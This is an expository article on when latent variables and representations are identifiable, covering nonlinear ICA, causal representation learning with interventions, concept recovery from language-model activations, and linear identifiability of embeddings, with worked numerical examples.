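1. Remove the noise. Noise blurs the distribution of f(z) in the same way in both models. A Fourier transform turns blurring into multiplication, and if the transform of the noise is almost never zero, one can divide it out. The two noise-free densities are therefore equal.
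2. Take logarithms. The log density of x is now a sum. It contains the products T(z)λ(u), some terms that depend only on u, and some that depend only on x. The last group includes the volume factor, which measures how much f⁻¹ stretches or squeezes space around x.
3. Subtract the equation for u₀ from the equation for each other value of u. Everything that depends only on x disappears, including the volume factor. This is why the mixing function can be almost arbitrary.
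4. Solve the nk linear equations that remain, LᵀT(z) = L̃ᵀT̃(z̃) + b. Since L is invertible, T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c for some matrix A and constant c, and a further argument shows that A is invertible too.

So far the theorem has reduced an unlimited choice of nonlinear functions to one unknown matrix. In the variance example, the first row of the result is z₁² = a z̃₁² + b z̃₂² + c, so z₁ could still depend on both z̃₁ and z̃₂. Smoothness rules this out. Wherever z₁ = 0, the gradient of z₁² is zero, so the gradient of the right-hand side must be zero there too. If a and b were both non-zero, that could happen only at the point z̃₁ = z̃₂ = 0, but z₁ is 0 along a whole curve. Either a or b must therefore be zero, and each latent variable in one model is a multiple of a single latent variable in the other.

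Khemakhem and colleagues prove this last step for smooth mixing functions in general when k is at least 2 and the functions T are twice differentiable, or when k is 1 and T both rises and falls, as z² does. The latent variables are then identifiable up to their order and a separate function applied to each.

If the sources are Gaussian and only their means change, T(z) is just z and the matrix A stays unknown. Suppose the means of two independent sources with variance 1 move from (0, 0) to (2, 0). After a 45-degree rotation, the means move from (0, 0) to (1.41, −1.41), and the rotated variables are still independent Gaussians with variance 1 in both periods. In practice, a label that shifts the mean of each latent variable but not its variance is therefore much less useful for recovering those variables than it may seem.

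The version by Hyvärinen and colleagues does not assume an exponential family. It requires 2n + 1 values of u at which the slopes and curvatures of the latent variables' log densities vary independently, so ten latent variables need 21 values. It excludes the case k = 1 as too simple, and it always recovers the variables individually.

### Learning from shuffled pairs

A theorem of this kind concerns what the distribution determines, and an analyst still needs a way to compute the sources. Hyvärinen and colleagues turn the task into classification. They pair each observation with its own value of u, then make a second data set by shuffling the values of u among the observations. A neural network learns to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones with a score of the form

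r(x, u) = Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u),

in which each learned feature hᵢ contributes separately. With unlimited data the best possible score is log p(x|u) − log p(x). The volume factor appears in both terms and cancels, so the score depends on the observation only through its sources. If u has enough variety, the features have to match the sources, up to order and a separate invertible function of each.

In the two-period example, the best score for the second period minus the best score for the first is 0.375s₁² − 0.693. For an observation with s₁ = 3, the difference is 2.68, so if the periods are equally long, the odds are about 15 to 1 that the observation comes from the second. A network can classify this well only if it computes s₁² in some form, however nonlinear the mixing was. The task doesn't require s₂, because its variance is the same in both periods. If there were a third period with a different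 variance for s₂, the task would require s₂ too.

Khemakhem and colleagues instead trained a variational autoencoder whose prior depends on u. They tested it on five artificial sources in 40 periods of 1,000 observations each. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient, which is the average correlation between the true sources and the learned variables under the pairing that makes it highest. Their method scored above 0.95, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources.

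They also found a weakness in an earlier contrastive method, which trains a network to classify observations by the period they come from. When they shifted the mean of one observed variable strongly between periods, the network could identify the period from that variable alone. It classified very accurately but did not separate the sources, so high accuracy is poor evidence of recovery when the training task has an easy solution. The autoencoder did not have this problem, because its training objective is a bound on the likelihood of the whole observation.

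### Checking the assumptions

Whether u varies enough is the easiest condition to check. Because the theorem treats the two models symmetrically, an analyst can compute L from the fitted weights. If L is invertible, every equally good model of the same kind belongs to the same equivalence class. But when L is barely invertible, small errors in the estimated log densities become large, because step 4 multiplies both sides by the inverse of L. With variances of (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5.1), these errors can grow about 600-fold, compared with less than threefold for (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4).

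Independence given u is harder to check because the sources are unobserved. For any single value of u, some nonlinear function always makes the latent variables independent, even if the true sources are dependent. But the model needs one function that does this for every value of u, and such a function may not exist. One reasonable test is to fit the model on some periods, freeze the mixing function, and check whether the recovered variables are also independent in a held-out period. This would also expose a mixing function that changes with u, for instance because someone moved the microphones between recordings.

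The damage from a slight dependence between the sources varies widely. If the sources in the linear example have a correlation of 0.1 in the second period, the recovered axes tilt by about 4 degrees when the variances are 4 and 1, but by about 40 degrees when they are 3.1 and 3. More data won't correct this. Large, clearly different changes in the sources therefore protect against both sampling error and mild dependence.

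Conditioning on a badly chosen auxiliary variable u can make independent sources dependent. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example x₁ = s₁ + s₂ with u = x₁. Once u is known, s₁ = u − s₂, so each source determines the other. The auxiliary variable must add information not already in x, which is a reason for caution with labels that annotators produced by looking at the images under study.

Conditioning on a good auxiliary variable can make dependent sources independent. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) describes two sources that depend on a common cause but are independent given that cause. Ordinary ICA can't recover them perfectly, even from a linear mixture. If the cause wasn't recorded, linear ICA can still tolerate some kinds of dependence. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove that pairwise mean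 independence is enough, meaning that the value of one source doesn't change the expected value of another. Two share prices that swing widely on the same days can satisfy this condition if the directions of the swings are unrelated. No weaker condition is enough, and in the paper's simulations enforcing full independence could make the estimates worse.

Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that their theorem also covered discrete observations, such as counts or yes-or-no answers, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that the latent variables can be recovered from discrete data.

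### Sparse mixing instead of side information

Often there is no suitable auxiliary variable. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) shows that a sparse mixing function can take its place if each source has a set of observed variables that share only that source. Zheng and Zhang later extended this condition.

Choosing the model with the fewest connections works even for linear mixtures of Gaussian sources, where rotation had seemed to make recovery impossible. For example, a questionnaire might have two questions that depend only on extraversion, two that depend only on anxiety, and one that depends on both, for a total of six connections between traits and answers. Any rotation that does more than relabel the traits connects each of the first four questions to both traits. Some angles remove one of the fifth question's connections, but the total is still at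 least nine. The model with the fewest connections therefore recovers the original traits.

In the nonlinear case, a source is connected to an observed variable if changing the source can change that variable. Zheng and colleagues require that the learned model have no more connections than the true one, and that the mixing function's derivatives vary enough across source values to rule out coincidental cancellations. Under similar conditions, *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) shows that the pattern of connections is identifiable up to relabelling.

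A sparse fit is only weak evidence that the true mixing was sparse, because any three correlated Gaussian variables, however they arose, have an exact triangular model with at most six of the nine possible connections. As a more specific check, *DSReg* (2026) estimates how many independent directions the derivatives of each observed variable span. It flags the variable if there are fewer directions than recovered connections, which indicates a spurious cancellation. Analysts can also refit the model from different starting points and check whether equally sparse solutions disagree.

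Small violations sometimes do little harm. Suppose that the questionnaire has only the four single-trait questions, but the two extraversion questions also depend slightly on anxiety, with weights of 0.8 on extraversion and 0.05 on anxiety. This model again has six connections. Rotating the traits by 3.6 degrees gives another model with six, in which the extraversion questions depend on one trait and the anxiety questions depend on both. We can't choose between the models by counting connections, but they hardly differ. If both weights were 0.8, the models would be 45 degrees apart.

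Li and colleagues, who combine sparsity with side information, note that 2n + 1 values of u are often unavailable. In their theorem, the required number depends on the largest group of latent variables that the pattern of connections does not separate. If no such group has more than two members, five values are enough for ten latent variables, instead of 21. With fewer values, one recovers the group as a block. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) uses a condition on the geometry of the sources' influences instead of requiring missing connections.

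### Theorems that survive small errors, and some that don't

No real mixing function satisfies a mathematical restriction exactly. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) studies data from x = As + ηh(s), a linear mixture of the sources s plus a nonlinear disturbance of size η. The analyst ignores the disturbance and applies ordinary linear ICA. For small η, and under some conditions on the sources, one can choose a solution whose mean correlation with the true sources falls short of 1 by at most Cη², where C depends on the problem but not on η. Halving η therefore cuts this bound to a quarter.

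A similar bound holds for mixing functions that nearly preserve small distances. The analyst has to find the model that best preserves distances among all those that fit the data, which is hard in practice, and then apply linear ICA. The assumption that mixing nearly preserves small distances has some support, because certain random functions come closer to preserving distances as the number of observed variables grows. Both results require exactly independent sources and unlimited data.

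Buchholz and Schölkopf also explain why some correct theorems are of little practical use. Suppose a theorem guarantees recovery for polynomial mixing functions. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely, including functions that scramble the sources. The theorem therefore rules out a false solution while still allowing others that are almost indistinguishable from it.

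One experiment illustrates the problem with piecewise linear functions, for which a theorem guarantees that Gaussian latent variables can be recovered up to a linear map. The experiment uses such a mixing function to approximate a rotation whose angle depends on the distance from the centre. A variational autoencoder started at the correct solution, but training moved it to a simple rotation of the observed data. The evidence for the correct solution was too weak to overcome the network's bias toward simple functions.

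The same difficulty affects a recent exception to the rule that non-Gaussianity does not help with nonlinear mixing. Manring and Huang (2026), in *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, consider sources whose density has a sharp corner, as the Laplace density does at its centre. They require the mixing function to be real analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function can neither create a corner nor smooth one away, so the corners of one model's density must coincide with those of any alternative model's. The models' latent variables must therefore agree up to order, sign and a shift. The percentile trick fails because the percentile function of a distribution with a corner is not analytic.

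But analytic functions can approximate functions that are not analytic, and Manring and Huang concede that for some bounded sources, their theorem holds in theory but not in practice. They suggest that sharper corners, which are harder to approximate, may make recovery easier. The auxiliary-variable theorem doesn't have this particular weakness because it hardly restricts the mixing function.

### How much data a network needs

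There is still very little reliable theory about sample size for nonlinear mixing. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, Jiang (2026) credits Lyu and Fu (2022) with the first such result for contrastive training and proposes that the number of observations should grow as d/(ε²Δ). Here d is the number of latent variables, ε is how far the mean correlation falls short of 1, and Δ measures how much the distribution of the latent variables differs between values of u.

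The formula can't be right in general, because Δ measures how large the changes are, not whether they differ from each other. If both variances rise from 1 to 3, Δ is about 0.43, so the formula gives a finite sample size even though no amount of data can solve the problem.

Jiang's experiments don't support the predicted rate either. Going from 500 to 10,000 observations should have reduced the error by 78%, but the error fell by about 0.4% in the best of 15 training set-ups and rose in most of the others. In one experiment, 5,000 observations with ten latent variables were enough for an error of 0.10. Another experiment with the same settings for all three quantities had errors between 0.53 and 0.65, which mostly grew during training.

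Jiang attributes the poor recovery to the optimization rather than the amount of data, with some evidence. When training started near the true solution, the error did fall as the data increased, but only from 0.58 to 0.51. Poor recovery is not inevitable, since the autoencoder of Khemakhem and colleagues did far better with 40,000 observations of five sources. For now, the most useful test is to simulate data with known sources and a similar amount of variation in u, and check whether the chosen method recovers those sources.

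## Causal representation learning: what interventions add

Nonlinear ICA recovers latent variables that are independent, at least given the auxiliary variable, but the variables that explain real data seldom are. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of images that may contain a sink and a mirror. These are different things, but they tend to appear together, so a method that requires independence would have to blend them. Squires and colleagues instead count variables as distinct if someone could intervene on each of them separately, for example by taking down the mirror and leaving the sink.

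Causal representation learning looks for variables of this kind together with their causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects.

### Two unknowns at once

Suppose that a maintenance backlog (v₁) leads to signal faults (v₂), and that in suitable units

v₁ = u₁,  v₂ = v₁ + u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The commuter sees neither v₁ nor v₂, only delays at various stations, which are some function of both.

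Even a full record of backlogs and faults would not show which causes which, because a model with the arrow reversed fits the same Gaussian distribution. When the variables are hidden, the data do not even show that there is an arrow. A model that uses u₁ and u₂ as the latent variables and leaves the addition to the mixing function also fits perfectly, and its two variables are independent, with no arrow between them. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) call this a spurious ICA solution.

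An intervention changes how one variable arises and leaves the rest alone. It is perfect if it cuts the variable off from its causes, and imperfect (or soft) if some of their influence remains. The railway could try three:

- It hires contractors, which lowers the average backlog by 2. In the rival's model, the average of u₁ falls by 2 and u₂ stays as it was, so both models describe a change in one variable.
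- It fits cheaper signals, which raises the variance of u₂ to 4. This is an imperfect intervention on faults, since the backlog still matters. Again the rival has no difficulty.
- It switches signals off by lottery, so that v₂ has variance 1 and no longer depends on v₁. The rival's second variable, u₂ = v₂ − v₁, now has variance 2 and a covariance of −1 with u₁. An intervention on a single variable has apparently made two unrelated variables dependent, which no perfect intervention can do.

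Only the lottery counts against the rival.

### A proof for two variables

The argument by von Kügelgen and colleagues uses data from ordinary months, months with a perfect intervention on v₁, and months with a perfect intervention on v₂. Suppose a learned model with variables z₁ and z₂ fits all three data sets. Let p be the true densities and q the learned ones, with a tilde for a density after an intervention.

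1. Divide the density of the data under the backlog intervention by the ordinary density. The mechanism behind the faults is the same in both, as is the volume factor of the mixing function, so they cancel and leave q̃₁(z₁)/q₁(z₁) = p̃₁(v₁)/p₁(v₁). If the intervention lowers the mean backlog by 2, the right-hand side is exp(−2v₁ − 2), which takes each value only once. The left-hand side does not involve z₂. So v₁ cannot change when z₂ alone changes, and v₁ is a function of z₁.
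2. In the lottery months, v₂ is independent of v₁, and z₂ is independent of z₁. For each fixed z₁, the map from z₂ to v₂ must therefore turn the same distribution into the same distribution. A smooth invertible map on a line can do that in only two ways, by matching percentiles in the same order or in reverse. Neither depends on z₁, and a continuous map cannot switch from one to the other, so v₂ is a function of z₂ alone.
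3. If the learned graph had no arrow, z₁ and z₂ would be independent in ordinary months. Then v₁ and v₂ would be independent too, and they are not.

The rival passes step 1 and fails step 2, the step that requires a perfect intervention.

These steps assume that the learned model attributes each intervention to the right variable. The analyst doesn't know the targets, so the proof must also rule out a model that swaps them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues do this with a "genericity" condition, which requires that some function of the ratio p̃₂(v₂)/p₂(v₂|v₁) has a different average in ordinary months than under the backlog intervention. They argue that only finely tuned mechanisms would violate this condition.

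Another of their conditions is that, for every value of v₁, the same ratio must always rise with v₂ or always fall. The intervention must therefore shift faults in the same direction whatever the backlog. The railway example violates this condition, because a large enough backlog causes more faults than any given lottery does. Every linear Gaussian model with an arrow also violates it, including those that von Kügelgen and colleagues used to test the theorem. Even so, in most of their 50 simulated cases, the model with the correct graph and targets had the best likelihood on held-out data, and only such models recovered the latent variables. A separate theorem covers the linear Gaussian case.

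### The main theorems

That theorem comes from *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023). *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) uses pairs of observations from before and after an intervention. *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables* (Morioka and Hyvärinen, 2023) requires no interventions. All the theorems require an invertible mixing function, and those that use interventions also require that the interventions leave this function unchanged.

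| Theorem | Mixing | Relations among latent variables | Data required | What the data fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each variable | The graph, and the variables up to order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any differentiable function | Linear with Gaussian noise | The same | The same |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Any smooth function | Any, subject to the conditions above | The same | The graph, and the variables up to order and a separate invertible function of each |
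| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any known number of variables | Any smooth function | Any | Two different perfect interventions on each variable, in known pairs | The same as for two variables |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Any smooth function | Any in which each variable is a smooth invertible function of its own noise | Pairs from before and after a perfect intervention on at most one variable, with every variable targeted in some pairs | The same as for two variables |
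| Morioka and Hyvärinen | A separate smooth function for each known group of observed variables | Pairwise between groups, asymmetric and sufficiently complex | One data set without interventions | The variables, up to order and a separate invertible function of each |

None of the interventional theorems requires the analyst to know which variable an intervention targeted. Von Kügelgen et al. and Brehmer et al. also assume faithfulness in the technical sense that influences along different paths never cancel exactly.

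Squires and colleagues read the graph off precision matrices, the inverses of covariance matrices. For backlog and faults, the ordinary precision matrix is [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]. An intervention that cuts the variance of the backlog to ¼ gives [[5, −1], [−1, 1]], and the lottery gives [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Subtracting the ordinary matrix leaves

[[3, 0], [0, 0]]  and  [[−1, 1], [1, 0]].

The matrix on the left has rank 1, so it acts along only one direction, and the matrix on the right has rank 2. In general, the rank is 1 if no other latent variable causes the target, and 2 otherwise. Invertible linear mixing doesn't change the rank, so the analyst can tell that the lottery targeted a variable with a latent cause, without knowing what either variable is. Squires and colleagues also prove that one intervention per variable is the minimum in the worst case. If one variable lacks an intervention,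 there are models with different graphs that cannot be distinguished with any amount of data.

Nonlinear mixing destroys this structure in the covariances, but Buchholz and colleagues recover it from the log-odds that an observation comes from the interventional rather than the ordinary data. For the lottery, with equal amounts of both, these log-odds are ½v₁² − v₁v₂. They train a neural network to tell the two kinds of data apart, with a last layer that can only produce expressions of this form. On artificial data with five or ten latent variables, the recovered variables had a mean correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 for an ordinary variational autoencoder. On simple images of two to ten balls, the mean correlation was 0.87 to 0.94.

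In those experiments, every intervention shifted the mean of its target. The theorem doesn't require a shift, but without one, training often failed to find the best solution. On one data set without a shift, the network reached a correlation of only 0.05, even though the mixing was linear.

Imperfect interventions identify much less than perfect ones. Under both linear and nonlinear mixing, they reveal which variables are ancestors of which, but not the individual arrows or the variables themselves. They reveal even this much only if they change how the target variable depends on its causes. Buchholz and colleagues show that if every intervention changes only the noise, the data are compatible with any graph. For nonlinear mixing, they also have to exclude interventions that set a variable to an exact value, although these sound like the most informative kind.

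Pairs of observations contain more information than separate data sets. In the setting of Brehmer and colleagues, the two observations in a pair share all noise except that of the intervention's target, as in two photographs of the same table before and after a robot arm flips a switch. For each possible target, the pairs lie on a different lower-dimensional surface in the space of all pairs, and the proof uses this to distinguish the targets. But nothing else may change between the photographs, and some subjects cannot be photographed twice. As *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) points out, biologists can measure each cell under only one intervention.

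The grouped setting suits measurements such as DNA accessibility, gene expression and protein levels in the same cell. Morioka and Hyvärinen assume that each kind of measurement depends only on its own group of latent variables, and that each group influences the others. Two variables in the same group are distinguishable if they influence the other groups in sufficiently different ways. The theorem excludes linear Gaussian relations, which Buchholz and colleagues require, so an analyst cannot simply choose the more convenient theorem.

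Where the data determine each variable only up to a separate invertible function, they do not determine the size of an intervention's effect in any particular unit. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable with interventional data alone. But they also show that each arrow has the same strength in all equivalent models, if strength is measured by how much the joint distribution changes when the arrow is cut. For backlog and faults, this strength is half a bit, whether one counts faults or takes the logarithm of their number. Some questions can be answered from the graph alone. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover the graph in certain measurement models from at most one intervention per hidden variable, without knowing the number of hidden variables in advance.

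### Recovering chosen concepts

One intervention per latent variable is a lot to require when there are thousands of variables. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) therefore tries to recover only the concepts that someone cares about. It defines a basic concept as a direction a in a latent space. The concept's value in an observation is the weighted sum ⟨a, z⟩ of the latent coordinates z. The mixing function can be any invertible differentiable function.

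They also replace interventions with filtering. To study redness, one keeps the images whose redness is close to some value b. If the filter has Gaussian error with variance σ², then

log p(z | filter) − log p(z) = −(b − ⟨a, z⟩)²/(2σ²) + constant.

Suppose most of the red things in the images are tomatoes. Filtering for red then also changes the share of tomatoes, but the correlation between red and tomatoes is part of both densities and cancels, so what remains depends only on the concept.

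The theorem requires at least n + 2 data sets, one of them unfiltered, to recover n concepts, and under mild conditions n + 2 are enough. Recovering five concepts in a latent space of 1,000 dimensions takes seven data sets, whereas recovering the whole space would take about 1,000. The filters must be sufficiently varied, and for any two concepts there must be a data set filtered by one but not the other. Each concept's value is then identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift. However, the analyst recovers whatever the filter responded to. If annotators asked to pick out truthful answers tend to pick confident ones, the recovered direction will partly track confidence.

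Rajendran and colleagues also tried to make LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, more truthful by editing its activations. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%. The best existing method reached 28.8% and changed the model's predictions less. The gain is modest, and the experiment does not test the theorem, because they assumed that the model encoded truth as a direction.

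*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in an unknown number of concepts. The autoencoder expresses the difference between the two texts' activations as a sum of a few learned directions. If the changes are diverse enough, these directions are identifiable up to order and scale. The earlier example in which sentiment and topic always change together is based on this method.

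Suppose that in 100 pairs both sentiment and topic change, by varying amounts. Every pair then needs two directions, and any two directions in the same plane will do, so sentiment and topic cannot be separated from the data alone. Now suppose that in 5 of the pairs only sentiment changes, and in another 5 only topic. The true directions can then be identified because they need the fewest non-zero entries. They need 90 × 2 + 10 = 190, compared with 195 if one direction is wrong and 200 if both are.

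But the sparsest model would be wrong if sentiment and topic moved in a fixed proportion in the other 90 pairs. A single blended direction would then describe each of those pairs, and a model with that direction and the sentiment direction would need only 90 + 5 + 10 = 105 entries. A guarantee based on sparsity must therefore assume both that concepts sometimes change separately and that they do not move in a fixed proportion when they change together.

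### What a claim should name

Joshi and colleagues want every claim about a language model's internals to name three things: the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question; the class of interventions needed to estimate it; and the equivalence class that the evidence leaves open. They sort estimands by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are observation, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

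Their example is a language model that refuses some requests. Let h be its activations at some layer, and let y record whether it refuses.

On the observational rung, a researcher finds that h predicts refusal, meaning that p(y|h) differs from p(y). The layer may still play no part in producing the refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both h and the refusal.

On the intervention rung, the researcher sets h to other values and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the usual refusal rate, where "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than observed it. A difference shows that editing this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. There may still be other routes to refusal, and the edit may fail on new kinds of prompt.

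A counterfactual question concerns one particular case. For example, if the model complied with a harmful prompt, a researcher might ask what change to h would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that prompt and run, and extending it to others requires a causal model of how the parts of the computation depend on each other.

Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single run, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with the same random numbers and an edited h, which no biologist can do with a cell. Generalizing to other prompts is the hard part.

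They also hold that identifiability depends on which interactions are available. For example, a magnet can reveal that only one of two iron filings is magnetised, but looking at them, weighing them and picking them up never will. Similarly, the equivalence class of an explanation shrinks when someone finds a new way to vary the data or probe the model. On this view, it makes little sense to call a feature identifiable without saying how one can interact with it.

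Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals to see how often claims went beyond the evidence. Roughly half could be read as doing so. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. For example, someone who writes that a layer "encodes" a concept may mean only that a classifier can detect it there.

Nanda and colleagues would judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks, not by whether it has found the true variables. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task is evidence about another only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the first and fail on the second. They are right, and they cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. But their own proposal is still unproven in practice. Researchers should be able to use identifiability theory to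 predict which changes in the data will break a method, and Joshi and colleagues leave testing such predictions to future work.

### Where the interventions come from

Laboratory biology is probably the best real source of interventions. Moran and Aragam describe Perturb-seq, which uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable, weaken or activate a chosen gene and then measures gene expression in individual cells. Even these experiments do not fit the theorems exactly. The experimenter chooses a gene, which is an observed variable, while the latent variables are programs that involve many genes, so disabling one gene may not change exactly one program. If an experiment only weakens a gene, the cell may still regulate the gene's remaining activity. The intervention would then be imperfect and would reveal at best the order of ancestors.

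Squires and colleagues suggest keeping only interventions that appear to target a single variable, and give a statistical test for this. In the linear case, an intervention on one variable changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2, so a higher rank suggests that the intervention affected several variables directly. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows interventions with several targets, but only if the mixing is linear and the interventions fix the values of their targets.

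The amount of data required is another obstacle. Squires and colleagues had measurements of about 90,000 lung cancer cells, covering 83 different mutations of one gene. In a simulation with realistic parameters based on these data, they used between one million and 100 million samples to recover the model.

Text that people have already written contains no interventions in the strict sense. For example, nobody randomly assigned the sentiment of film reviews. Reviews from different years or websites do form different environments, but they differ in vocabulary, subject, length and readership at once, while the theorems assume one change at a time. A person or a language model can rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment, but the rewriter then decides what else has to change. The pair therefore reflects the rewriter's idea of sentiment, as well as any habitual edits.

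McCormick describes a historical case of two variables that usually occurred together. Many nineteenth-century doctors blamed disease on bad air. Foul smells did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up often improved health, because smells and microbes mostly occurred in the same places. Germ theory became convincing only when new evidence separated smells from exposure to microbes. Mendel, by contrast, controlled which pea plants he crossed, so a few visible traits were enough to reveal how inheritance works.

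Passively collected data sometimes contain such separations by accident, as in the ten unusual pairs of texts. Where they don't, identification requires some other assumption. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) studies models that generate images from text and assumes that the sparsest causal graph compatible with the data is the true one. It treats a concept such as "bicycle" as the effect of its parts, which are dependent because only certain arrangements of wheels and frame count as a bicycle. Under further conditions, each concept is then identifiable up to the order of the concepts and an invertible function applied to each one separately. The argument needs no interventions, but it depends on the true graph being sparse, which the model's fit to the data alone cannot confirm.

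Researchers who study a trained network can intervene on it almost without limit, since they can set any activation to any value. But these interventions change only the predictor. To learn whether signal faults delay trains, the commuter would still need data from the railway.

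## How far training fixes a predictor's internal representation

The theorems so far concern models with explicit latent variables, which language models lack. A language model computes a list of numbers, its internal representation, from the text so far and uses them to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers nevertheless derive explanations from these numbers, so it matters whether another model with the same predictions would have to compute the same numbers.

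### Inner products and the freedom they leave

Let x be the text so far and y a candidate for the next token. The network computes a vector f(x), the embedding of the text, and stores a vector g(y), the unembedding, for every token. The score of a token is the inner product f(x)·g(y), and the model converts scores into probabilities by

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

Image classifiers usually have the same last step, with class labels in place of tokens.

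Now choose any invertible matrix A, and replace f with Af and g with A⁻ᵀg, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Every score stays the same, because

(Af)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = fᵀg.

For example, take f = (1, 2), g = (3, 1) and A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. The inverse transpose of A is [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], so f′ = (3, 2) and g′ = (3, −2). The old inner product is 3 + 2 = 5 and the new one is 9 − 4 = 5. Adding the same vector to every g(y) also leaves the predictions unchanged, because it changes all the scores for a given text by the same amount.

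### Equal predictions force a linear relation

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved the converse, that if two models of this form make the same predictions and their tokens are diverse enough, their embeddings can differ only by a linear map. For the proof, let M be the number of dimensions.

1. Compare two tokens, a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels, so log[p(a|x)/p(b|x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
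2. Do this for M pairs of tokens and collect the differences g(a) − g(b) as the columns of a matrix L. The M log-odds are then Lᵀf(x).
3. A second model with the same predictions has the same log-odds, so L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
4. If L and L′ are invertible, f′(x) = L′⁻ᵀLᵀf(x). The matrix L′⁻ᵀLᵀ is the same for every text.

The diversity condition requires that some choice of pairs makes both matrices invertible. This takes at least M + 1 tokens, and language models have many more. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens. A similar argument, with varied texts instead of varied tokens, fixes the unembeddings up to a linear map and a shift.

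Suppose a model has two dimensions and three tokens, with g(punctual) = (0, 0), g(late) = (1, 0) and g(cancelled) = (0, 1). If it gives "late" a probability of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, then f(x) must be (log 3, log 1) = (1.10, 0). If "cancelled" were not in the vocabulary, the second coordinate could be anything.

The embedding is the model's log-odds in different coordinates. The theorem therefore needs no assumption about how the text arose, but it also provides little information about hidden causes. It applies only to the last layer, which can almost be read off from the outputs, and no comparable theorem covers the earlier layers. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the models' last layers were much closer to being linearly related than three earlier layers were.

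### What one can still claim

If a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from activations) works on f with weights w, a probe with weights A⁻ᵀw gives the same answers on Af, so the property is linearly decodable from both. The probe that training finds may still depend on the coordinates, because training often penalizes large weights, and A changes which weights are large.

Single axes lose their meaning, as they do under any linear ambiguity, and angles and distances change too. Two texts with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and 1.41 apart, but the matrix A from the example above moves them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees and 1 apart. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of how similar a model's embeddings of two texts are, rises from 0 to 0.71, though the predictions stay the same.

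Some researchers still want to treat angles and distances as meaningful. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument by Kornblith and colleagues that representations should count as equivalent only if they differ by a rotation or reflection, partly because rotating a network's representation doesn't change how gradient descent trains it, but stretching does. This is a reasonable way to compare networks trained in the same way, but the angles then depend on the training procedure as well as the predictions, so anyone who interprets them needs evidence about both.

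### Directions that no prediction uses

The diversity condition can fail, for example when the embeddings have three dimensions but all the unembeddings lie in a plane. The component of the embedding perpendicular to that plane then affects no score, so it can vary with the text in any way. It might even encode the language of the text perfectly.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves what equal predictions imply without the diversity condition. The proof projects each model's embeddings and unembeddings onto the parts that contribute to the scores. For any two models with the same predictions, these parts have the same number of dimensions and are related by an invertible linear map, even if one model has more dimensions overall. The models can differ arbitrarily outside these parts.

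They used this result to study a well-known regularity of language models. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that the differences are parallel, within the contributing part, exactly when there is a non-zero constant β such that

log[p(easy|s)/p(easiest|s)] = β log[p(lucky|s)/p(luckiest|s)]

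for every text s. If β is 1, any text that makes "easiest" four times as likely as "easy" also makes "luckiest" four times as likely as "lucky". Parallelism is therefore a fact about the predictions, and all the equivalent models have it or none of them do. It needn't involve meaning, since the same holds for any four strings of random characters.

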